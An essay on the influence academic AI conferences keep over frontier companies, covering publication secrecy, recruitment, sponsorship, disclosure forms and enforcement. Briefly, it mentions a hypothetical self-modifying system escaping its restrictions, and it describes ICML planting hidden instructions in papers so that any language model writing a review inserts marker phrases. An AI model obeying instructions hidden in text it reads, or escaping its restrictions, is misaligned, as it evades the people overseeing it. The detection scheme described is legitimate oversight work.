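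In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its formal rules for vetting papers to protect its lead. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper under these conditions (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

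DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere. Little is publicly known about how the embargo has worked since. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described it again in August 2026 without mentioning any change.

DeepMind's staff have also objected to limits on what they may say outside papers. In November 2026 they challenged contract clauses that place lifelong restrictions on criticizing the company, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts, but the researchers want the old contracts changed too.

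OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

Anthropic told Albergotti that it would publish all its safety research but, for competitive reasons, hold back findings on capabilities. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company had instead said it held them back to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. Both reasons may be sincere, and outsiders can't tell which one applies in a particular case.

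Meta was the exception in early 2024, when it still published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The company also never published a technical report on Llama 4, its flagship model that year.

### How far the companies have withdrawn

Companies' share of conference papers began to shrink before ChatGPT's release. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 at the five conferences they studied, then fell notably. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar pattern among papers that acknowledged company funding at ten conferences. Competition over chatbots therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest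 that large companies may be moving to their own channels because they no longer need conferences to attract attention.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts each year's most-cited AI papers by type of organisation behind them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) introduces the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models.

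| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded share of papers at ten conferences | 11% in 2020 | 9% in 2022 | Leaves out NeurIPS |
| Company papers among the year's 100 most cited | 19 in 2022 | 6 in 2024 | Seems to leave out papers written with universities |
| Average transparency score | 58 in 2024 | 40 in 2025 | New criteria, and four new companies |
| Meta's transparency score | 60 in 2024 | 31 in 2025 | New criteria |

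These figures overstate the withdrawal in some ways. The conferences have grown so fast that a falling share of papers can still be a rising number. Google alone contributed to seven of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, so the figure of six presumably excludes its joint work with universities. The four companies that joined the transparency index in 2025 all scored in the bottom half, which lowered the average.

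The figures are also weak evidence about the frontier companies, since a company author may work for a carmaker or a bank. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked at five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found some evidence of a general decline in published research on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

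OpenAI and Anthropic had much less publishing to withdraw from than Google DeepMind did. Strauss and colleagues counted 969 papers from Google DeepMind between January 2020 and March 2025, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic, crediting each organisation in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. The researchers collected Anthropic's work from its website because OpenAlex, the database they used for most of the others, contained none of it. Anthropic became a frontier company without many conference papers, which suggests that such a company does not need them.

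Startups in general may have even less need to publish. In July 2026, Science reported on a bioRxiv preprint that found more than half of the AI startups it studied had never led a paper. OpenAI alone drew nearly 40% of the citations.

Evidence of the withdrawal is clearest for training details. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. In 2025, companies built 91.6% of the models that Epoch AI considered notable. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without training code and four with open-source code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source code as lacked training code.

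Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, does not make up for this. Anyone can then run the model but may still not know how to make one like it. The transparency researchers rated DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as quite opaque even though all three had released weights.

### What the companies still publish

Safety research is the main exception to the withdrawal. Strauss and colleagues classed 16% of the companies' papers as work on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Safety papers are also a growing share of what the main conferences accept, and researchers from these three companies have co-written many of them.

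Companies don't publish all their safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work that showed weaknesses in Google's own models, and other work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A paper on how a model fails may be very useful to safety researchers and embarrassing to the company that sells the model. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise after a model is released, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. They think commercial incentives partly explain the gap, although the universities' share was only 6%.

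This pattern gives conferences the most influence over the wrong work. If ICML refused all papers from frontier companies, it would lose many on detecting deception or supervising strong models, and hardly any on the training methods that give the companies their lead. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may publish code and data once these no longer give them a competitive edge. If so, the same is probably true of many of their capabilities papers, and a refusal would come after the company had already got most of the benefit.

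### Whether the companies still need the conferences

Conferences cannot reject papers that companies never submit, which is the simplest argument against the reach premise. Even when a company does submit a paper, the decision may come too late to matter. Suppose DeepMind had embargoed a method in November 2025 and submitted it to NeurIPS by the May 2026 deadline. The program chairs would have decided in late September, more than ten months after the embargo began. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, DeepMind would by then have needed less than 40% of the original compute to reach the same capability, and it might already have replaced the method.

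People who think conferences still matter reply that researchers want to publish and will leave a company that stops them. DeepMind seems to be a good test. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the careers of technical staff, found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the company's main attractions.

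Where the leavers went suggests that most of them did not leave mainly to publish. Over the previous year, 25% of them joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI, so at least 60% went to companies that also keep valuable methods private. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's published work on protein structures, moved to Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, the highest ratio among the four companies Nolan compares, although it had said publicly that it withheld its capabilities findings.

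Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. One former engineer complained that people had joined a research laboratory and then had to build products for Google. This complaint is related to concerns about publishing but distinct from them, since a researcher could miss open-ended science without caring whether a conference accepted the results. Some may also have chosen Anthropic because it publishes safety research. The remaining 40% could include people who went to universities, but Nolan gives no figure for them.

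A stronger reply is that companies also need new recruits, whom they meet at conferences and often choose by their papers. Zeki estimates that the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At those rates, about half of OpenAI's technical staff and three-fifths of Anthropic's would have joined in the past year, even if nobody had left. A company growing this fast is vulnerable to a change of opinion among the people it wants to hire, many of whom learned at conferences what their field admires.

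Conferences would affect the frontier companies' supply of recruits only indirectly. A student with five accepted papers on computer vision can take a job training frontier models, and no program chair will see the resulting work. Refusing papers on general capability would not prevent this. A norm that made such jobs look bad might, but students would have to value their colleagues' approval more than a very large salary. Experienced staff can also move from one frontier company to another, as DeepMind staff did, without going through a conference.

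Some people are trying to establish a different norm about where researchers work. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026) reports that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, has been urging researchers to stay out of the largest technology companies and publish openly. If many of them did, conferences would regain some of their reach. But capabilities research would also become easier to copy, so advocates of slowing AI might not welcome the change.

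The last reply is that frontier companies depend on academic work. Josh Albrecht of the startup Imbue told Albergotti that the most successful AI companies were building on methods from Google or universities. If so, a conference could influence a company that submits no papers by influencing the academics whose work the company uses.

The evidence that this dependence continues is mixed. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers increasingly cited one another and cited fewer papers without funding. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between the companies they studied and universities. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, because authors often don't cite older ideas that everyone uses, and companies may read work that they never write about. The citation data also end in 2022.

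Even if companies do depend on academic research, conferences could use this only by discouraging academics from doing the research or making it public. If conferences just rejected the papers, company researchers could still read them on arXiv. Academics also find it hard to test methods at the scale where the largest gains appear. Daniel Zhang of Stanford HAI told Albergotti that Stanford researchers often complained that they lacked enough compute even for their doctoral theses. A norm that held back academics but not companies would mostly restrain people who could not build a superintelligence anyway.

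Of the three replies, the one about recruitment is the strongest argument that conferences have influence, because it depends far more on what young researchers think of the companies' work than on whether the companies publish it.

### Publishing a method and building a system

Under a norm against publishing, researchers would keep a dangerous method to themselves, whereas under a norm against building, they would not develop the dangerous system at all. The two are easy to confuse because a conference would express both by refusing a paper. A company that built an uncontrolled superintelligence in complete secrecy would obey the norm against publishing while breaking the norm against building in the worst possible way.

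| Question | Norm against publishing | Norm against building |
|---|---|---|
| What should researchers do? | Keep the method private | Leave the system undeveloped |
| Who can notice a breach? | Anyone who reads the paper | Mostly people inside the company |
| What would a frontier company lose? | Little, since it already keeps its best methods private | Its central project |
| What would an academic lose? | A publication | A research topic |

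In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on fission so that Germany could not use them, but many then helped to build the atomic bomb. Their silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed that the subject had disappeared from Western journals, guessed the reason and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme.

In the bird flu dispute, the researchers could prevent a laboratory accident by halting their experiments, as they did, but not by withholding details from publication. The main danger from superintelligence would likewise come from building and running it, so a conference that wants to prevent a loss of control needs a norm against building it.

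A conference that refuses a paper should explain which norm it is applying. If it says only that the method is too powerful to share, it may add to the authors' prestige and make them more attractive to a company that wants to use the method privately. It could instead say that nobody should pursue the work until the result can be reliably controlled. That objection applies equally to unpublished research, but making it means passing moral judgement on work the conference has not seen.

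Frontier companies would probably find the norm against publishing convenient. They could describe keeping commercial secrets as responsible, and their smaller rivals would lose a source of free methods. Some of their secrecy may really be responsible, so the commercial motive alone does not discredit it. But a company that supports the norm has not shown that it would accept limits on what it builds.

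### How refusing papers could increase secrecy

Publishing can help a company's reputation and recruitment, but it also helps competitors. If a conference started refusing papers on general capability, or printed criticism beside them, the company would gain less from publishing and still reveal just as much to competitors. Managers who had allowed some of this work to be published would have less reason to continue.

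The most candid papers might be the first to disappear. Reviewers would have an obvious reason to object to a paper that described how a self-modifying system had once escaped its restrictions, but not to one that reported only higher benchmark scores. Companies would learn to remove accounts of such failures or keep the whole paper private. Safety researchers elsewhere would then have fewer failures to study, and governments would get less advance warning. Stanford HAI already complains that missing training code makes it harder for outsiders to audit development and check companies' safety claims.

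Warnings from employees would become more important if papers revealed less. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration at DeepMind in London over restrictions on what staff may say. A conference that pushed research out of public view would rely partly on employees whose contracts discourage them from describing that research.

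Companies may also set up their own forums. In September 2026 Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, where their researchers and outsiders can discuss questions about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes its aim as making complex academic research accessible to the public. A company can use such an institute to present its work to an interested audience without a program committee's approval, though the institute does not replace NeurIPS and its founders probably did not intend it to.

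The risk of added secrecy is probably modest at the frontier companies, because they already withhold their most valuable methods for commercial reasons. The risk is greater at universities and smaller companies, which publish more of what they know. A conference could reduce it by asking for disclosure and refusing only declared attempts to build an uncontrolled superintelligence. Researchers would then have no new reason to hide ordinary capabilities papers.

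### Why some people want more secrecy

Some people would welcome this side effect, because all the companies may progress more slowly if each has to discover methods for itself. Suppose three companies each find 100 different ways to cut training compute by 0.2%. If they publish everything, each can use all 300 and needs about 55% of the original compute. If they keep their discoveries secret, each needs about 82%. Anthropic presumably had this kind of effect in mind when it said it did not want to speed up progress.

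The benefit shrinks if the companies make the same discoveries. If all three discovered the same 100 methods, each would need 82% of the original compute with or without secrecy, and they would have wasted a lot of work. Methods also spread when people change jobs. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic is not allowed to take documents but is unlikely to forget which experiments failed.

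Competitors can also catch up quickly once they know something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a model with similar abilities. Secrecy may have delayed others by only about four months. However, DeepSeek might have taken longer without its own earlier research, and some of OpenAI's other methods may have stayed secret for longer.

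The case for secrecy is stronger when the danger comes from many people having the method. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti cites, warns that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safety features and misuse it. Publication can also revive work that a company has abandoned. IBM developed an early design for simpler, faster processors in 1975 but set it aside for lack of a commercial use. Berkeley researchers learned of it five years later and spent years developing it, and nearly every smartphone now uses the approach. Reviving a method for uncontrolled self-improvement in the same way could be dangerous.

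A single builder may be enough to cause a loss of control over AI, and secrecy could leave that builder further ahead and with fewer outside critics. Jack Clark of Anthropic warned in 2024 that a very small group could come to hold insights that are "hard to publish". He wanted governments to fund large computers for universities so that academics could make such discoveries too. This would help outsiders understand the strongest models, but it might also increase the number of groups able to build them. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how many groups are already close to a superintelligence and whether an informed outsider could stop one of them.

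### When AI agents do the research

Professional norms influence people who want the respect of their colleagues. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now do a growing share of the frontier companies' research. Agents do not need accepted conference papers to finish a doctorate, obtain a visa or keep a job offer. A company could train its agents to refuse certain projects, but the company itself would choose the limits.

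Automation also weakens the reply about recruitment. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who do all its research, and 100 of them leave because of a new norm. If they were about as productive as the others, the company loses a tenth of its output. If agents later do nine-tenths of the work, the same 100 departures reduce output by only about a hundredth. The company could probably make up even that loss by buying more compute, without recruiting any graduates.

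The few people who direct the agents would matter more, though. If 20 people decided which experiments to run and which results to build on, three resignations might delay a project that 100 would not have delayed before. These people hardly need conference acceptances but may still care what other scientists think of them. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive both signed the July request for tools to pace AI development, which suggests they want others to see them as responsible.

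If research sped up, conference decisions would lag further behind it. A seven-month wait between submission and presentation is tolerable if a team needs a year to develop its next method. If AI agents can develop several methods in that time, reviewers would still be judging the first while the company trained models with the fourth. Program chairs could use AI to shorten review, but they would still receive only what the company chose to submit.

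Authorship may also lose some of its value. A long list of papers used to show that a researcher could produce ideas and carry out difficult experiments. If agents did most of both, recruiters would have less reason to count papers, and a rejected paper would do less damage to a career. A researcher's reputation for judgement and honesty might then matter more than the number of publications. Colleagues could withhold respect from someone who let agents build a system that nobody could control, even if no paper about it appeared, provided they knew who had given the order.

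## What conferences control besides the acceptance of papers

A company that never submits a paper on its best training methods may still want a stand at NeurIPS, a list of students looking for jobs and a speaker on the main stage. Conferences control all of these, and they also decide what authors must disclose and when. Some of these powers influence companies that peer review now hardly affects, so the argument about superintelligence is stronger if conferences use them as well as rejecting papers.

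### Sponsorship and recruiting

In 2026, ICML charged book publishers $1,000 to exhibit. Other exhibitors paid between $18,000 and $100,000 and got access to a recruitment database. The $100,000 Diamond package also included a large stand and an interview room. According to an ICML fact sheet (2026), 20,456 people attended in person, more than twice the total for 2024.

Amazon Science's *ICML 2026* lists Amazon as a sponsor of the conference, and the computing company HPC-AI bought a Diamond package. NeurIPS listed ByteDance and several trading firms among its 2025 Diamond exhibitors, alongside Google and other regular sponsors. Lambda, a Diamond exhibitor that rents out computers for AI, advertised itself there as "The Superintelligence Cloud". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic bought one of the top two packages that year.

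A conference could refuse an exhibition stand to any company that says it is building superintelligence but does not explain how people would control it. The organisers could rely on the company's public statements, so nobody would have to judge a training method. Companies meet students at these stands, and recruitment is probably the frontier companies' main remaining reason to care about conferences. In its 2024 invitation to exhibitors, NeurIPS called their "alignment with the scientific community" paramount, but it meant collaboration and technical relevance.

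FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021 after the company forced out the two leaders of its AI ethics team. Google did not reinstate them. NeurIPS and ICML do not seem to have publicly dropped a sponsor over its research.

A frontier company that was refused a stand would lose little in practice, because it could still advertise online or invite students to dinner at a nearby hotel. The conference might lose more, since ten Diamond packages at ICML are worth a million dollars. The refusal would matter mainly as a public sign of disapproval, and students would understand it that way only if the organisers explained it.

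### Talks, workshops and awards

Nobody is entitled to give a keynote talk, so organisers can pass over a speaker without accusing them of wrongdoing. They can also give critics a large audience. ICML's six keynote speakers in 2026 included Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI.

Conferences have more discretion over workshops. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals and told reviewers to consider each proposal's broader impacts as well as its scientific merit. Under those instructions, the organisers could already reject a workshop on self-improving AI that ignored human control, or ask for a session on human control. But they would have to state their reason for a rejection, because more than three-quarters of proposals are rejected anyway and applicants could not otherwise tell why theirs was.

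Awards could influence famous researchers who no longer need acceptances but may still want prizes. So far, awards have encouraged work on more capable language models rather than discouraging it, as when NeurIPS honoured the GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers. In 2024 NeurIPS gave a best paper award to work whose first author was being sued by ByteDance, a former employer, for allegedly sabotaging colleagues' training runs. The organisers said the committee had judged the papers on scientific merit alone. An award committee that wanted to discourage a line of research would have to abandon that principle, or at least qualify it.

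### Rules about authors' employers

A conference could also refuse papers because of where their authors work. Such a rule would be easy to administer, since authors must list their employers on the submission site. It would also affect a company's entire research staff, including people who publish only on harmless subjects. A NeurIPS rule of this kind caused a lot of anger in March 2026.

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in San Diego and must obey US sanctions law. On 23 March it released a handbook that linked to a US Treasury search tool for sanctioned organisations. Readers concluded that NeurIPS would refuse papers from all of these organisations, including Huawei and the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned in protest.

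The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). CAST stopped funding members' trips to the conference, and two other Chinese associations urged their members not to submit papers. Some researchers outside China also objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) quotes Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, who refused to review for NeurIPS and called the policy absurd.

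NeurIPS apologised on 27 March. It said the search tool covered many more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). It changed the link and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations.

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that even after the apology, CAST would not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing scientists. A Chinese researcher who had been an area chair said that many peers feared for their careers and had decided not to submit. Total submissions still rose by 42% that year, but the total does not show how many Chinese authors stayed away.

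Much of the anger was about a government deciding who could take part in science. Researchers themselves could draw up a list of companies building uncontrolled superintelligence, and that list would at least concern AI research. But excluding those companies' papers would punish employees for decisions they did not make, and many of the excluded papers would be about safety. People would also suspect national bias if most of the companies came from one country. A conference could not easily ignore that suspicion, because China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS the year before.

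### What a compute form could reveal

Conferences can demand information without rejecting any papers. In 2026 CVPR required every author team to submit a five-part form about the computing power used for its paper.

| Part | What authors report | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hardware they used | Yes |
| 2 | Compute for the main result and for the strongest rival method | No |
| 3 | Compute for the whole project, including failed experiments | No |
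| 4 | Anonymised training logs | No |
| 5 | Confirmation of the answers, and any comments | Yes |

The required parts of the form take about five minutes to complete. CVPR also clarified that authors could withhold their data for competitive or proprietary reasons, as long as they submitted the form and explained why.

CVPR uses its compute forms to find out whether researchers with more computing power have an advantage, and it hopes the results will help make the case for giving poorer institutions more compute. The answers do not affect acceptance, because CVPR did not want to penalise large projects. Reviewers and area chairs never see the forms, and CVPR deletes the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference.

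A reader could not reliably identify a large capabilities project from the required answers. A student who borrowed eight processors for an afternoon and a company that ran eight of the same model for two months could describe their hardware identically. Part 3 would distinguish them, but it is optional, so a company that wants to hide the scale of its work can leave it blank. Even a complete form covers only the submitted project, so a frontier company could truthfully report a small experiment while using the same method in a training run thousands of times larger.

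A conference that wanted to find such projects could make Part 3 compulsory and show the largest totals to its ethics chairs. This might reveal some ambitious projects at universities and smaller companies. Authors have little reason to lie on the current form because nothing depends on it, but if a high number led to an ethics review, some would report a lower one, and the organisers could rarely check.

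CVPR also gives awards for efficiency, based partly on how much compute a method needs for each improvement in performance. If the hypothetical optimiser described earlier were tested on images, its designers could compete for an award. CVPR therefore rewards some of the progress that a norm against advancing general capability would discourage.

Asking who funds the work may be more useful. ICML requires authors to disclose financial conflicts of interest, such as industry funding for a study that promotes the funder's product. The program chairs see the full disclosure during review, and accepted papers carry a short public statement. A conference could also ask whether a frontier company funded the project or plans to use the method. Authors would usually know who funded them, though they might not know the company's plans.

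### Carrying an ethics flag to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues found that most researchers whose papers were rejected did not change their research in response to an ethics flag, and proposed that conferences keep track of flags. Researchers who resubmitted a flagged paper would confidentially tell the new conference what kind of concern the reviewer had raised, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the objection. An independent ethics reviewer would assess the concern afresh. The paper's ordinary reviewers and area chair would not learn about the earlier review, so a mistaken flag would be less likely to prejudice them.

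This would reach everyone who relies on a second submission, which includes most students. Conferences already share the names of people who break their rules, so they have some experience passing on sensitive information. The new conference could check many of the declarations against ICLR's public reviews, but it could check those for papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML only if those conferences shared their records.

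The workload would be considerable. Reviewers flagged 1,100 papers at ICLR 2026. If about three-quarters failed, as in Nishi and colleagues' whole sample, and all went to the same conference next, that conference would have to reassess about 820 papers. It would need 164 ethics reviewers at five papers each.

A shared record of flags would help most with concerns that reviewers already notice, such as missing consent. If researchers submitted an openly reckless plan for superintelligence to one conference after another, each would see the earlier flags. But the record wouldn't help with the optimiser, because nobody would have flagged it.

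### Reviewing a project before it is finished

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to require an ethics submission before authors can submit the full paper. Reviewers could then question the data or the experimental design while the researchers could still change them. Some psychology journals already review study plans in advance, under a system called registered reports, and promise to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

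The closest precedent in AI is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. In its first-year survey, more than half of the researchers felt that the review had influenced their projects. Its panel can recommend against funding, whereas a conference has no money to withhold at that stage. A conference could refuse to consider the finished paper, but the authors might not have chosen a conference yet and could pick one without the requirement.

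Scale is another obstacle to early review. In 2026 NeurIPS received about 750 times as many papers as the Stanford panel reviewed in its first year. If each early submission took a reviewer only 20 minutes, NeurIPS would need more than 10,000 extra hours of reviewing. Early review would also require authors to reveal their plans to reviewers who might be competitors.

Organisations that hand out computing time could copy Stanford's approach more easily than conferences could. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academics access to large computers and could ask for an ethics review of the most ambitious projects first. This would cover researchers who cannot afford such machines themselves, but not frontier companies, which own or rent their own.

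### Why ICML could reject 497 papers

In March 2026 ICML punished hundreds of reviewers for breaking a ban on language models. It had offered reviewers two policies, one that banned the models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to accept the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under the ban used a language model in 795 reviews.

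To detect this, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any language model to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. A person then checked every match. The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

At ICML, one author of each paper must be nominated as a reviewer. Of the offenders, 398 were nominated reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of its submissions. The rejections also penalised the offenders' co-authors, which gives research groups a reason to police their own members. Some reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility, so at least part of the profession seems to have thought the penalty fair.

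The case shows that a large conference will impose a severe penalty when it can detect a breach and the offenders had agreed to the rule. Neither condition holds for work towards uncontrolled superintelligence. The ICML organisers could find evidence in the reviews submitted to them, but a company's training runs give conference organisers no evidence to examine. The reviewers had also agreed not to use a language model, while most AI researchers have agreed to nothing about superintelligence. Even at ICML, the method caught only careless offenders, because a reviewer who knew about the hidden instruction could easily remove it.

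A conference could ask authors to declare that they are not helping to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. It would depend on their colleagues to report false declarations. NeurIPS already has an address for reporting violations of its Code of Ethics and reserves the right to investigate them even after publication. But it has no power to search a company's records, and an employee who reported a colleague might be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

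NeurIPS enforced a more disputed rule the same year, requiring authors in its position paper track to write their papers mostly themselves. NeurIPS (2026) used a commercial detector of AI-written text and rejected 178 of 969 submissions, or 18.4%. For another 123, it asked for evidence that the ideas were the authors' own, such as earlier drafts. The track's chairs admitted that the community was in "substantial disagreement" about how to deal with AI-written papers.

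This precedent is more useful because the chairs acted without consensus and, when a paper's compliance was in doubt, made its authors prove that they had followed the rule. A conference could similarly ask anyone submitting a paper on a self-modifying system for records showing who approved each change. The records could be false, and the requirement would affect only authors who had described such a system openly. But reviewers would no longer have to determine from the paper alone whether people had remained in control.

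### Volunteers, employers and rival conferences

All of these measures need people to run them, and volunteers are already scarce. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review workshop proposals in 2026 and recruited 353. ICLR reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its conference that year. Enforcement also creates work. After ICML deleted the reviews that broke its ban, some area chairs had to look for replacements at short notice. Early review would take thousands of people, while a few organisers can decline a sponsor or choose a different speaker in an afternoon.

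Some conference organisers work for companies that build or sell advanced AI. The NeurIPS 2026 committee, for example, includes staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. ICML bars program chairs from deciding on papers where they have a conflict of interest, and conferences could extend this rule to decisions about sponsors and speakers. But if they excluded everyone who works for these AI companies, they would lose many of their most experienced organisers.

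Researchers who felt unwelcome could also start their own conference. After the sanctions dispute, Chinese scientific bodies asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make their events more competitive, The Wire China reports. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote that researchers could not always tie their destiny "to rules formulated by others". New conferences can succeed quickly in this field, as ICLR has since it began in 2013.

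However, researchers are strongly loyal to established conferences. The China Computer Federation lowered its rating of IJCAI, but this did not reduce submissions from Chinese researchers in 2026, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Most authors would probably stay with NeurIPS or ICML unless a rival offered equal prestige.

A rival conference devoted to general capability might gain prestige sooner than most new conferences, because frontier companies could fund it and recruit there. The older conferences would then lose their influence over the researchers they most wanted to persuade. But a separate conference would also make those researchers easier to identify, and students planning academic careers might not want to be seen there, though students who wanted to work for the companies wouldn't have that worry.
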